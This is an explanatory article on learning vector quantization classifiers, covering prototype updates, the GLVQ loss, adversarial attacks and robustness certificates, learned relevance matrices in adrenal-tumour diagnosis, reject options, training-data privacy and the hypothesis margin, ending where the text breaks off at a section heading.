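# Learning vector quantization as an interpretable classifier: prototypes, learned metrics, adversarial robustness and accuracy

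## How learning vector quantization classifies, and what an adversarial example is

Learning vector quantization (LVQ) is a family of machine learning methods for sorting inputs, such as images or medical measurements, into a fixed set of classes. An LVQ classifier holds a modest number of learned examples, called prototypes, each with a class label, and gives a new input the label of the closest prototype. The Finnish computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen introduced the method in the late 1980s. The field has stayed small but active. Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, found 665 journal articles that named the method in their title or abstract by November 2013, with applications in image and signal processing, biomedicine and industry.

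People have valued LVQ mostly because they can follow its decisions by looking at the prototypes and checking the distances. Around 2019, researchers also began to test its robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Both the explanation and the robustness of an LVQ decision depend on where the prototypes are and how the classifier measures distance.

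### Prototypes and their cells

This kind of classifier treats an input as a list of numbers, called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The input is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per feature. A prototype is a list of the same length, so it lies in the same space, and a prototype for images can be printed as an image. Each prototype's label stays fixed throughout training, and every class has at least one prototype.

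Under the nearest-prototype rule, a classifier computes the distance d(x, w) from the input x to each prototype w and outputs the label of the closest prototype. The distance is usually Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between features, but other distances also work, and training can even adjust the distance itself. Any classifier that follows this rule is a nearest prototype classifier, however it gets its prototypes, and LVQ is the family of these classifiers that learns them.

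The rule divides the space into a Voronoi partition, in which each prototype has a cell containing the points closer to it than to any other prototype. With Euclidean distance, the border between two neighbouring cells lies on a midplane, the flat surface halfway between the two prototypes and perpendicular to the line that joins them. A border separates classes only where the prototypes on its two sides have different labels. The boundary between classes therefore consists of flat pieces of midplanes, as Kohonen, Kangas and colleagues (1992) explain in *LVQ_PAK*, the manual for their software package. With enough prototypes, those pieces can approximate a curved boundary.

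The older nearest-neighbour method works in almost the same way, but it stores every training example and gives a new input the label of the closest one. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, treat it as the special case in which the whole training set serves as prototypes and nothing is learned. Every decision requires a search through all the data, and one mislabelled example creates a small region of the wrong class around itself. A few carefully placed prototypes produce much smoother borders between classes, so Biehl, Hammer and Villmann (2017), in *Prototype-based Models for the Supervised Learning of Classification Schemes*, expect such a classifier to do better on new data.

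The expectation holds only partly. Voráček and Hein compared the methods on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Nearest neighbour with all 60,000 training images stored classified 96.9% of the test images correctly. Their classifier reached 97.3% with 4,000 learned prototypes, while an earlier LVQ model reached 95.8%. Learning prototypes therefore greatly reduces storage and search, but whether it also improves accuracy depends on the training method.

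Another relative is k-means, which also summarizes data by a few representative points. It alternates between assigning each data point to its closest representative and moving each representative to the average of its points. K-means doesn't use labels, so a group it finds may well contain points from two classes. It is still useful for choosing where LVQ prototypes start. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, ran k-means separately within each class and started LVQ training from the result.

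### Kohonen's update

Kohonen's original algorithm, LVQ1, takes one training example x at a time, finds the closest prototype (the winner) and moves only that prototype. The winner moves toward x if its label is right and away from x if its label is wrong:

w ← w + α(x - w), if w and x have the same label

w ← w - α(x - w), if they have different labels

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. Kohonen and his team recommended starting below 0.1, and their software then reduces it steadily.

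Suppose there are two features and two prototypes, one at (1, 1) for class A and one at (5, 1) for class B. A training example x of class A is at (2, 3). Its distance is √(1² + 2²), about 2.24, to the A prototype and √(3² + 2²), about 3.61, to the B prototype. The A prototype is closer and has the correct label, so it moves toward x. With α = 0.05, it moves by 0.05 × (1, 2) to (1.05, 1.10), which cuts its distance to x by 5%, to 2.12. If x had belonged to class B, the A prototype would still have been closer, but it would have moved away from x by the same amount, to (0.95, 0.90). The B prototype doesn't move in either case. After many passes through the training set, the prototypes tend to settle in places typical of their classes.

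LVQ1 is a heuristic that Kohonen did not derive from a quantity for training to minimize. In practice it converges slowly and depends on where the prototypes start. A later variant, LVQ2.1, moves two prototypes at once: the nearest prototype of the right class, w+, and the nearest prototype of a wrong class, w-. If x lies near the midplane between them, LVQ2.1 pulls w+ toward x and pushes w- away. This adjusts the border directly, but Sato and Yamada showed in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization* (1995) that it can also make the prototypes diverge. Each prototype moves in proportion to its distance from x. When the classifier already gets x right, w- is farther away than w+, so the push is stronger than the pull. Over many steps the prototypes drift apart without limit and accuracy suffers. Kohonen's manual advises using LVQ2.1 only with a small learning rate and relatively few steps.

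### The loss of generalized LVQ

Sato and Yamada's remedy, generalized LVQ (GLVQ), starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on an example and that training tries to reduce. Let d+ be the distance from x to w+, and d- the distance from x to w-. The central quantity is

μ(x) = (d+ - d-) / (d+ + d-)

Since distances are never negative, μ lies between -1 and 1. It equals -1 when x is at w+, 0 when x is equally far from both prototypes, and 1 when x is at w-. The classifier gets x right when μ is negative and wrong when it is positive.

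GLVQ normally uses squared Euclidean distances. Squaring simplifies the derivatives and does not affect which prototype is nearest, but it does change the value of μ. In the example above, d+ = 5 and d- = 13, so μ = -8/18, about -0.44. Unsquared distances would give about -0.23.

Training minimizes the sum of f(μ) over all training examples, where f is an increasing function. The method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the prototypes a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one example, a step does this:

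w+ ← w+ + α f′(μ) · d- / (d+ + d-)² · (x - w+)

w- ← w- - α f′(μ) · d+ / (d+ + d-)² · (x - w-)

Here f′ is the slope of f, and α absorbs a constant factor. The other prototypes do not move. For the example, take f(μ) = μ and set α = 1 to make the movement visible. The A prototype then moves from (1, 1) to about (1.04, 1.08), and the B prototype moves from (5, 1) to about (5.05, 0.97). The loss μ falls from -0.44 to -0.49.

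The prototypes move in the same directions as in LVQ2.1, but by different amounts. The step for w+ now contains d- as a factor, and the step for w- contains d+. When the classifier gets an example right, this pulls w+ toward the example more strongly than it pushes w- away. In the calculation just given, w+ moves by 0.090 and w- by 0.056. With sensible starting positions, the classifier gets most examples right, so attraction dominates and the prototypes converge. Sato and Yamada tested this on two-dimensional data with one prototype per class. The distance between the prototypes kept growing under the LVQ2.1 rule but settled under the GLVQ-type rule.

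The choice of f also matters. Sato and Yamada used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steepest at μ = 0, so that examples near the border move the prototypes most. On data that no straight line could separate, training with the sigmoid reduced the errors to the lowest achievable number, while training with f(μ) = μ did not.

Their larger test was on printed Chinese characters in 500 classes, with one prototype per class. GLVQ classified 99.95% of the test characters correctly, against 99.89% for LVQ2.1. That is about half as many errors, but the counts were small, roughly three against seven among 6,500 test characters. The value of μ was also useful for detecting likely errors. Refusing to classify any character with μ at or above -0.02 would have removed all the remaining errors while rejecting 0.08% of the characters. The loss has remained in use because lowering μ increases d- relative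 to d+, so training can enlarge a safety margin around the examples. This experiment could hardly show that benefit.

### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could completely change the output of a neural network, a classifier made of layers of simple computing units. The same altered image often fooled other networks trained independently. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) treats this as both a security flaw and a failure of interpretability, since a classifier that reacts to invisible changes must be relying on something other than what people see in the image. Voráček and Hein list similar results for nearest-neighbour classifiers, support vector machines and decision trees, so simplicity alone does not make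 a classifier safe.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ, chosen so that the classifier gives x + δ a different class from x. The adversarial example is x + δ, which must be a valid input, so a pixel, for example, cannot be darker than black. The robust radius of x is the size of the smallest change that alters the decision. In the two-prototype example, with the prototypes back at (1, 1) and (5, 1), the midplane is the line on which the first feature equals 3. The shortest move from the input (2, 3) to this line is 1 to the right, so the robust radius of that input is 1.

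"Smallest" presupposes a way of measuring δ, and the literature mainly uses three norms:

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all features.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature.

For δ = (0.3, -0.4) they give 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The differences look harmless in two dimensions and become very large in an image. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Compare a change to one pixel with a faint change to all of them:

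| Change to the image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every pixel by 0.1 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The faint overall change is one-fifth as large as the single-pixel change in the ℓ∞ norm, but more than 150 times larger in the ℓ1 norm. A claim that a classifier withstands "small" changes therefore has no definite meaning without a specified norm.

A threat model states the norm and the maximum size ε of the changes that an attacker may make. Two common threat models for MNIST are ℓ∞ with ε = 0.3, which lets every pixel shift by almost a third of the full range, and ℓ2 with ε = 1.58, which lets at most two pixels change fully from black to white. Such limits are meant to keep the changes small enough that a person would still read the same digit. Voráček and Hein note that pixel norms are a poor measure of how similar two images look to people, so the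 limits are more a working convention than a model of human sight.

Most of the evidence on the robustness of LVQ comes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Khan and colleagues add Imagenette, a ten-class selection of larger photographs. Ordinary neural networks classify MNIST almost perfectly, but defending a classifier on it against attack is much harder.

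### Why surviving an attack proves less than a certificate

An attack is a procedure that searches for an adversarial perturbation. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's parameters and can compute which way to change each pixel to raise the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the classifier's outputs, or prepares the perturbation on another classifier and tries it on the target. A failed attack of either kind does not prove that the classifier is robust, because a different search might still find an adversarial perturbation.

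In the two-prototype example, if an attack varies only the second feature of the input (2, 3), the point never crosses the border, however far it moves. A tester who relied on this attack would report unlimited robustness, even though a move of 1 in the first feature changes the decision.

Real tests go wrong in much the same way. In a 2019 study, Saralajew and colleagues attacked a GLVQ classifier that had 128 prototypes per class and was 95% accurate on unaltered MNIST images. They allowed ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. The fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel once in the direction that raises the loss, reduced accuracy to 43%. An attack that repeats the shift in small steps reduced it to 9%. When they took the most damaging of four attacks for each image, accuracy fell to 5%. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated the classifier's robustness at least eightfold.

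Many defences for neural networks have been similarly overstated. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts two well-known reviews. One found that seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 merely made the gradients useless to an attacker, and it bypassed all seven. The other examined thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 and broke every one. *Position* (2025) describes a cycle in which each defence counters the attacks known at the time and the next attack defeats it. Khan and colleagues recall that defensive distillation, for instance, was supposed to cut the success rate of attacks to 0.5%, but a later attack succeeded against it every time. They also cite a re-test of 49 defences with a standard set of four attacks. Accuracy was lower than first reported in all but one case, and in eight cases it was lower by more than 30 percentage points.

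A certificate proves a lower bound on the robust radius of a given input, whereas an attack searches for a change that alters the decision. If the certificate is correct, no change smaller than the bound can alter the decision, whatever method the attacker uses and however much the attacker knows. The certificate does not cover changes outside its threat model, such as larger changes or changes that are small only in a different norm.

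Researchers report three kinds of accuracy, all as shares of the whole test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets right. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under the attacks tried. This is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower it. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share that the classifier gets right and for which a proof shows that no allowed change to the input can make it wrong. Some papers instead give an attack success rate, which *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) defines as a share of the inputs that the classifier initially got right. If clean accuracy is 95% and the attack success rate is 20%, robust accuracy is therefore 80% of 95%, or 76%.

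Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, report all three figures for a GLVQ classifier on MNIST. The classifier measures distance to its prototypes in the ℓ∞ norm, and the threat model is again ℓ∞ with ε = 0.3. Its clean accuracy was 96.3%, its empirical robust accuracy 83.6% and its certified robust accuracy 79.4%, so its true robust accuracy was between 79.4% and 83.6%. Voráček and Hein later used a stronger attack and a tighter proof on the same classifier to narrow this interval to between 80.8% and 81.0%.

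The interval can be wider. For a GLVQ classifier with Euclidean distance, the 2020 certificate covered 34.4% of the MNIST test images against ℓ2 changes up to 1.58. Voráček and Hein computed the exact figure as 67.1%. A low certified accuracy may mean that the classifier is fragile, or only that the certificate underestimates its robustness.

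## What can be inspected in a prototype decision, and what cannot

Someone who wants to know why an LVQ classifier gave a particular answer can inspect four things:

- the prototypes, which show what the classifier compares inputs with;
- the distances from the input to the winner and to the runner-up, meaning the nearest prototype of any other class;
- the share of each feature in the gap between those two distances;
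- the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different answer, which researchers call a counterfactual.

All four come directly from the calculation behind the decision, so explaining it doesn't require a second model. But they apply to different questions and can point to different features.

### One decision, feature by feature

Suppose a classifier uses four blood markers to label tumours as benign or malignant, with one prototype per class. The figures below are made up. Marker values are in standard deviations above the average for healthy people. The last column is the squared difference from the benign prototype minus the squared difference from the malignant one.

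| Marker | Patient | Malignant prototype | Benign prototype | Squared difference, malignant | Squared difference, benign | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| Total | | | | 7 | 9 | +2 |

The squared distances are 7 and 9, so the answer is narrowly "malignant". With Euclidean distance, the entries in the last column add up to exactly this gap of 2. Marker 1 contributes 3 towards "malignant" and marker 4 contributes 1 towards "benign". Marker 3 is the patient's most unusual value, but it has no effect on the answer because it is equally far from both prototypes.

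The smallest change in Euclidean distance that alters the classification moves the input straight toward the midplane between the prototypes. It lowers marker 1 by 0.21, marker 2 by 0.14 and marker 4 by 0.07, a Euclidean length of 0.27. Lowering marker 1 alone by 0.33 also alters the classification. That change is larger in the ℓ2 norm but smaller in the ℓ1 norm, so the smallest counterfactual depends on the norm, as does the smallest attack.

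Marker 2 appears in the first counterfactual although its entry in the gap column is zero. The patient lies midway between the prototypes on that marker, but the prototypes are 2 apart on it, so changing the patient's value can still help reverse the decision. A doctor should therefore expect the list of markers that led to the decision to differ from the list of changes that would reverse it.

The counterfactual of length 0.27 is also the smallest adversarial perturbation of this patient's data. It is useful as an explanation only if the change means something to a person. Saralajew and colleagues found that many of the altered digits that fooled their GLVQ classifier resembled blends of two digits. One attack had to add part of another digit, such as the horizontal bar of a 2. The images that fooled an ordinary neural network looked much less like real digits. This is a judgement by eye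 from a small set of pictures, but it suggests that GLVQ counterfactuals can be meaningful even for images.

### What the relevance matrix adds

Euclidean distance gives every feature the same weight. Generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ) learns a matrix Ω along with the prototypes, and multiplies both inputs and prototypes by it before measuring the distance:

d(x, w) = (x - w)ᵀ ΩᵀΩ (x - w)

The product ΩᵀΩ is the relevance matrix. Each diagonal entry gives the weight of one feature, and each off-diagonal entry gives the weight of a pair of features. For example, if Ω is the single row (1, -1), the distance is (a - b)², where a and b are the input's differences from the prototype on two features. An input that is 3 higher than the prototype on both features is then at distance 0, while one that is 1 higher on the first and 1 lower on the second is at distance 4. The feature-by-feature table still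 works with such a distance, but part of the gap now comes from pairs of features.

A study of adrenal tumours shows what a reader can learn from this matrix. The adrenal glands, on top of the kidneys, produce steroid hormones. Around 2% of people have an adrenal tumour, and scans often cannot distinguish a benign adenoma from the rare and dangerous carcinoma. In *Urine Steroid Metabolomics as a Biomarker Tool for Detecting Malignancy*, Arlt, Biehl and colleagues measured 32 steroids in urine from 102 patients with adenomas and 45 with carcinomas. They took the logarithm of each value and scaled it relative to values from 88 healthy people.

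The classifier in *Matrix relevance LVQ in steroid metabolomics based classification of adrenal tumors* (Biehl, Schneider and colleagues, 2012) had two prototypes, one for adenomas and one for carcinomas. It was trained 1,000 times on random selections of 133 patients and tested each time on the other 14. The table gives averages over these runs. The area under the curve is the chance that the classifier ranks a random carcinoma as more suspicious than a random adenoma. The last column gives the share of carcinomas detected at the threshold where this share equals the share of adenomas correctly cleared.

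| Distance and markers | Area under the curve | Detected = cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, 32 markers | 0.873 | 82% |
| One weight per marker, 32 markers | 0.928 | 86% |
| Full relevance matrix, 32 markers | 0.965 | 90% |
| Full relevance matrix, 9 leading markers | 0.960 | 88% |
| Full relevance matrix, 3 leading markers | 0.942 | 87% |

Pregnenediol, pregnenetriol and tetrahydro-11-deoxycortisol (THS) had the largest diagonal relevances in more than 95% of the runs. All three are breakdown products of steroid precursors, which fits the biology, since carcinomas tend to produce steroids inefficiently and leave unfinished precursors behind. The results for markers 8 and 12 were more surprising. Each predicted very little alone, and both received low weights when the classifier could only weight markers singly, but their combination was important in the full matrix.

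Much of the practical benefit came from finding the markers. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, reached only 0.925 on all 32 markers because it overfitted, but 0.957 on the nine that GMLVQ had selected. The review *Future Directions in Diagnosis, Prognosis and Disease Monitoring of Adrenocortical Carcinoma* lists a 2015 study of 152 other patients in which THS was again the most informative steroid.

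The performance figures need more caution. *How to Differentiate Benign from Malignant Adrenocortical Tumors?* objects that the 2011 study included carcinomas that had already spread, which are not hard to diagnose. Arlt and colleagues reported that 36 of the 45 carcinoma patients had metastases. Bancos, Taylor and colleagues (2020) ran a harder test in *Urine steroid metabolomics for the differential diagnosis of adrenal incidentalomas*. They trained GMLVQ on 15 steroids from 139 earlier patients and applied it to 2,017 people with newly found adrenal tumours, of whom 98 had carcinomas. The area under the curve was 0.946, close to the original result.

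The threshold for "high risk" was set so that more than 65% of the patients above it should have carcinoma. Only 35% did, though this was still better than the 20% for tumour size or scans alone. Carcinomas made up 29% of the training patients but only 5% of the new ones, which probably accounts for most of the shortfall. Nobody could have predicted the shortfall from the prototypes and relevances, because they describe how the classes differ and not how common each class is.

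### Where the explanation weakens

The GLVQ loss does not constrain prototypes to be valid inputs. Training pushes w- away from examples, which can move a pixel's value below black or above white. Saralajew and colleagues let their prototypes leave the valid range and warned that some might be impossible to interpret as a result. Keeping every pixel within the range lowered accuracy by less than 1%. A valid prototype may still be atypical of its class. A loss that gives most weight to examples near the border between classes, as Sato and Yamada's sigmoid does, places prototypes where they separate the classes well, which may not be where most members of the class lie.

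Correlated features cause more trouble, because they allow several relevance matrices to fit equally well. Suppose two markers always rise and fall together, so that an input differs from every prototype by the same amount t on both. Together they then add t² to the distance, multiplied by the sum of the four matrix entries that concern them. Every matrix with the same sum gives the same distances and the same decisions. Each of these has a sum of 1:

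| Weight of marker A | Weight of marker B | Each of the two entries for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | -4.5 |

The first matrix suggests that marker B is irrelevant, the second that marker A is, and the last that both matter enormously. On the data at hand, the classifier behaves identically with all five. (It would behave very differently if someone changed one marker without the other, which is one reason why Ω also affects robustness.)

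Regularization can settle the choice by adding a preference for some matrices over others. One rule is to choose the Ω with the smallest sum of squared entries among all those that give the same distances on the training data. Here that is the fourth row. This makes the answer reproducible, but the equal weights come from the rule and are not evidence that the two markers matter equally in the body. Another penalty stops Ω from flattening whole directions of the data. Saralajew and colleagues considered it for MNIST, but the calculation was too numerically unstable to train a suitable model.

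Repeated training gives only limited evidence that the leading markers are better than the alternatives. All 1,000 adrenal runs began with equal weights and used largely the same patients, so gradient descent would tend to break a tie between equally informative markers the same way each time. Retraining on only the three leading markers is a better check because it shows that these three nearly suffice, although three others might have done as well.

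A large number of prototypes also makes a classifier harder to inspect. A doctor can study two steroid profiles in a few minutes, but the GLVQ model that Saralajew's team attacked has 1,280 prototypes. Using one prototype per digit instead of 128 lowered accuracy on MNIST from 95% to 83%. A reader still needs only the winner and the runner-up to follow a single decision, but would have to survey all the prototypes to know how the classifier will behave in general, and few people will do that.

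One response is to build sparser models, with fewer prototypes or fewer features. The nine-marker adrenal classifier is an example, and *Learning Vector Quantization for the Real-World* (Brinkrolf, 2023) used regularization to make GLVQ rely on fewer features. Another response is to have each prototype cover more variation. In generalized tangent LVQ (GTLVQ), a prototype is a flat subspace, defined by a central point and several directions in which an input can vary without changing its distance to the prototype. With one such prototype per digit, each with 12 directions, Saralajew and colleagues reached 95% accuracy on MNIST, the same as with 1,280 ordinary prototypes. This leaves 130 images to inspect, though 120 of them show directions of change, which are harder to understand than digits.

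Tangent prototypes also help with the last difficulty, that distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to visual similarity. Suppose an image shows a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, on a black background. Shifting the stroke sideways by one pixel flips 40 pixels between black and white, a Euclidean distance of √40, or about 6.3. Erasing it changes only 20 pixels, a distance of about 4.5, so the stroke is closer to a blank image than to its own shifted copy. The winning prototype therefore may not be the one that looks most like the input, though a user who sees it will naturally assume that it is.

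If a tangent prototype includes a direction that approximates small image shifts, those shifts add little to the distance. But the directions come from the training data, and a flat subspace can approximate only modest changes. Many researchers instead measure distance between features computed by a neural network, which makes the distance much harder to inspect. The problem is milder for data such as steroid profiles, where each feature has a fixed meaning and there is no equivalent of a shifted image.

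### Abstaining, and explaining why

The nearest-prototype rule gives every input a class, even one that lies halfway between two prototypes or resembles nothing in the training data. A reject option lets the classifier abstain. It computes a certainty score for each input and withholds the answer if the score is below a threshold, usually so that a person can decide. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing, in *Rejection Strategies for Learning Vector Quantization*, compared several scores, including these three:

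- Relative similarity is the gap between the distances to the runner-up and the winner, divided by their sum. It equals -μ from the GLVQ loss if the winner's class is right.
- Border distance is the distance from the input to the midplane between winner and runner-up.
- Winner distance measures only how far the input is from the winner, and a large value means low certainty.

The fictitious patient has a relative similarity of 2/16, or 0.125, and a border distance of 0.27. Suppose marker 3 were 13 instead of 3, an extreme value that probably signals a faulty measurement or an unfamiliar disease. Both squared distances would grow by 140, to 147 and 149. The relative similarity would drop to 0.007, but the border distance would still be 0.27. Both measures are therefore low for close calls, but only relative similarity also responds to outliers.

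Fischer and colleagues tested the scores on one artificial and four real data sets, with one prototype per class. They knew the true class probabilities for the artificial data, so they could compute the best possible rejection rule. Relative similarity and border distance came close to it. Winner distance alone did poorly on every data set, perhaps because ambiguous inputs were more common than outliers. Combining border distance with winner distance nearly always worked best, but it requires two thresholds. The researchers recommended relative similarity with GMLVQ as a simple choice that performs almost as well.

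In the adrenal test, Bancos and colleagues similarly placed patients whose estimated chance of carcinoma was between 10% and 65% in a moderate-risk group. The group contained 668 people, a third of all patients, and 13 of the 668 had carcinoma. A group that large would leave doctors with much of the original work. When the researchers also considered tumour size and scans, only 70 patients remained at moderate risk.

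The study also included 65 people with other malignant tumours, for which the classifier had no prototype. The classifier rated 30 of them as low risk, 28 as moderate and 7 as high. Strictly, these ratings were not errors, because the test is only for adrenocortical carcinoma. But they show that the classifier can give a confident answer for an input outside its known classes, and that a reader who sees only the two prototypes cannot tell when this happens.

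A patient may want to know why the classifier rejected their case. In *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues explain a rejection with a counterfactual, which is the smallest change to the input that would have made the classifier certain enough to decide. They measure the change in the ℓ1 norm, which favours altering few features. For each prototype, their algorithm finds the smallest change that would satisfy the threshold if that prototype were the winner, and it then keeps the smallest of these changes. For relative similarity and border distance, each step is a standard optimization problem that a computer can solve quickly.

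If the threshold for relative similarity were 0.2, the classifier would reject the patient in the table, meaning it would decline to give a diagnosis. Raising marker 1 from 2 to 2.22 would be enough for a firm "malignant". That explanation is correct, but it omits marker 3, whose unusual value partly explains the low score. Lowering marker 3 from 3 to 2 would also prevent the rejection, but the algorithm selects marker 1 because it needs a smaller change.

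Artelt and colleagues measured how often such omissions happen on four medical and chemical data sets. They added noise to a random 30% of the features, selected the inputs that the classifier rejected because of the noise, and counted how many of the noisy features the counterfactual changed. On average, it changed at least 96% of them with relative similarity and between 45% and 72% with border distance.

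The lower figures arise partly because some explanations change few features. On the breast cancer data, nine of the 30 features were noisy, but the border-distance counterfactuals for ordinary rejections changed only about four, too few to include all nine. Using the nearest accepted training example as the explanation recovers every noisy feature, but only because it typically changes all 30. The experiment did not measure how many features without noise an explanation included, so the high scores overstate how well the explanations identify the noisy ones.

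None of these measurements involved people. Artelt's team considers it unclear whether explanations of this kind help anyone and calls for a proper user study. The adrenal trial tested the classifier's accuracy. The hospitals never saw the urine results while they were treating the patients, so the trial could not show whether doctors make better decisions when they can read the classifier's prototypes and relevances.

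### What prototypes reveal about the training data

A prototype is informative because it summarizes real examples, and for the same reason it can expose them. Brinkrolf showed that GLVQ can reveal private information about people in the training set. The simplest case is LVQ1 with two well-separated classes, where each prototype settles at the average of its class. Anyone who knows the prototype w and all members of the class but one can work out the missing member x′:

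x′ = (n + 1)w - (x₁ + … + xₙ)

If a prototype is the average of five patients and its marker value is 3, the five patients' values add up to 5 × 3 = 15. If four of those values are known and add up to 10, the fifth must be 15 - 10 = 5.

A single training example can measurably shift a GLVQ prototype, even though GLVQ prototypes are not simple averages and this formula does not apply to them. In *Differential privacy for learning vector quantization*, Brinkrolf, Göpfert and Hammer trained GLVQ on two clusters of 50 points each, with and without one additional outlier 10 units from the centre of its class. Over 400 repetitions, the outlier shifted the prototype by 0.11 on average, enough for a statistical test to detect. In another experiment, one prototype had to represent two equally large clusters and ended up at either with equal probability. With ten more points among 1,200, it ended up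 at the same cluster every time.

The risk is greater if an attacker can watch the training. In federated learning, several users train a shared model and send only their updates to a central server, to keep their data private. But a GLVQ update is a multiple of x - w, so it points along the line through the training example x and the prototype w. Schubert and Villmann (2024), in *About Vector Quantization and its Privacy in Federated Learning*, used this to reconstruct training images in a test with one user and 1,000 MNIST images. The reconstructions were poor early in training, but in a late example the recovered digit was almost identical to the original, scoring 0.97 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

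The main remedy is differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data hardly affects what the training produces. Formally, the probability of any outcome may change by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny constant. A smaller ε means stronger privacy: ε = 0.75 allows a factor of about 2, and ε = 2.5 a factor of about 12. Brinkrolf, Berger and Hammer (2018), in *Differential private relevance learning*, achieved this for GLVQ and GMLVQ by limiting the influence of each example on a training step and adding random noise. With one prototype per class, accuracy changed as follows:

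| Data | Classifier | No privacy | ε = 2.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 70,000 images | GLVQ | 81.5% | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| MNIST, 70,000 images | GMLVQ | 85.2% | 83.3% | 78.1% |
| Landscape patches, 2,310 | GLVQ | 85.4% | 83.7% | 52.1% |
| Landscape patches, 2,310 | GMLVQ | 91.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

On the large data set, adding noise for privacy barely reduces GLVQ's accuracy. GMLVQ loses more accuracy because even small errors in the relevance matrix cause wrong decisions. Accuracy falls most on the small data set, because the same noise has a larger effect when there are fewer examples. This is a problem for medicine, where data are both sensitive and scarce. The adrenal classifier was trained on fewer than 150 patients, and its relevance matrix was the part that doctors most wanted to read.

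Brinkrolf and colleagues also tried two methods that train GLVQ on many subsets of the data, combine the resulting prototypes and add noise. Averaging over separate subsets gave acceptable accuracy on real data only when privacy was weaker (ε of 2 or more). The other method picks the prototypes that lie closest to most of the rest. It has stronger theoretical guarantees, but in high dimensions it needed so much noise that the classifier became useless.

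*Privacy-preserving nearest prototype classifier* demonstrates LVQ1 training on data that stay encrypted, which is feasible because the model is so small. Encryption protects the examples during training, but once someone decrypts and publishes the prototypes, these can leak as much as prototypes trained on unencrypted data.

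## The hypothesis margin: a lower bound on the size of any successful attack

The hypothesis margin is half the difference between the two distances that explain a prototype decision. No change to the input smaller than this margin can alter the classifier's answer. Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues introduced the margin for LVQ in *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm* in 2002, before most research on adversarial examples, to study accuracy on new data. Saralajew and colleagues turned it into a robustness certificate in 2020.

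### Moving the input or moving the prototypes

The sample margin is how far an input can move, in any direction, before the classifier assigns it to another class. For a single input, this is the robust radius, measured in the classifier's own distance. The hypothesis margin is how far the prototypes can move before the classifier assigns the input to another class. Each prototype can move in its own direction, and the size of the overall move is the largest distance that any one prototype travels.

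Suppose class A has one prototype at (0, 0) and class B has one at (4, 0), with Euclidean distance. The border between the classes is the line where the first feature equals 2. The input (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the A prototype and 3 from the B prototype, so the classifier assigns it to class A. Its sample margin, the distance to the border, is 1. The quickest way to change its class by moving the prototypes is to move A directly away from the input and B directly toward it. After each has moved 1, both are at distance 2 from the input, so the hypothesis margin is also 1.

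Every unit of such movement closes the gap between the two distances by 2. The hypothesis margin of a correctly classified input is therefore half the gap:

m(x) = ½ (‖x - w-‖ - ‖x - w+‖)

The bars mean the Euclidean length of a vector. If the classifier gets x wrong, m(x) is negative and there is no correct classification for an attack to change.

The two margins agree for (1, 0), but not for most inputs:

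| Input | Distance to A | Distance to B | Hypothesis margin | Distance to the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 3.16 | 4.24 | 0.54 | 1 |
| (1, 30) | 30.02 | 30.15 | 0.07 | 1 |
| (-1, 0) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The hypothesis margin is never larger than the smallest successful attack. Crammer and colleagues proved this by observing that moving the input by δ changes its distances to the prototypes exactly as moving every prototype by -δ would. Every successful attack therefore corresponds to a prototype move of the same size that also changes the classification. The reverse is not true, because prototypes can move in different directions. For the input (1, 3), the shortest prototype move sends A down and slightly left while B goes up and left. Shifting the input cannot reproduce both movements at once, so an attack has to be larger.

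The sample margin is hard to compute when there are many prototypes, because the border is then made of pieces of many midplanes. It is also sensitive to small changes in the prototypes. The input (1, 30) is one unit from the border, but moving each prototype by 0.07 can put the border on the input, so one small training step could reduce its sample margin to zero. The hypothesis margin is easy to compute and reflects this sensitivity.

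### What the margin implies for new data

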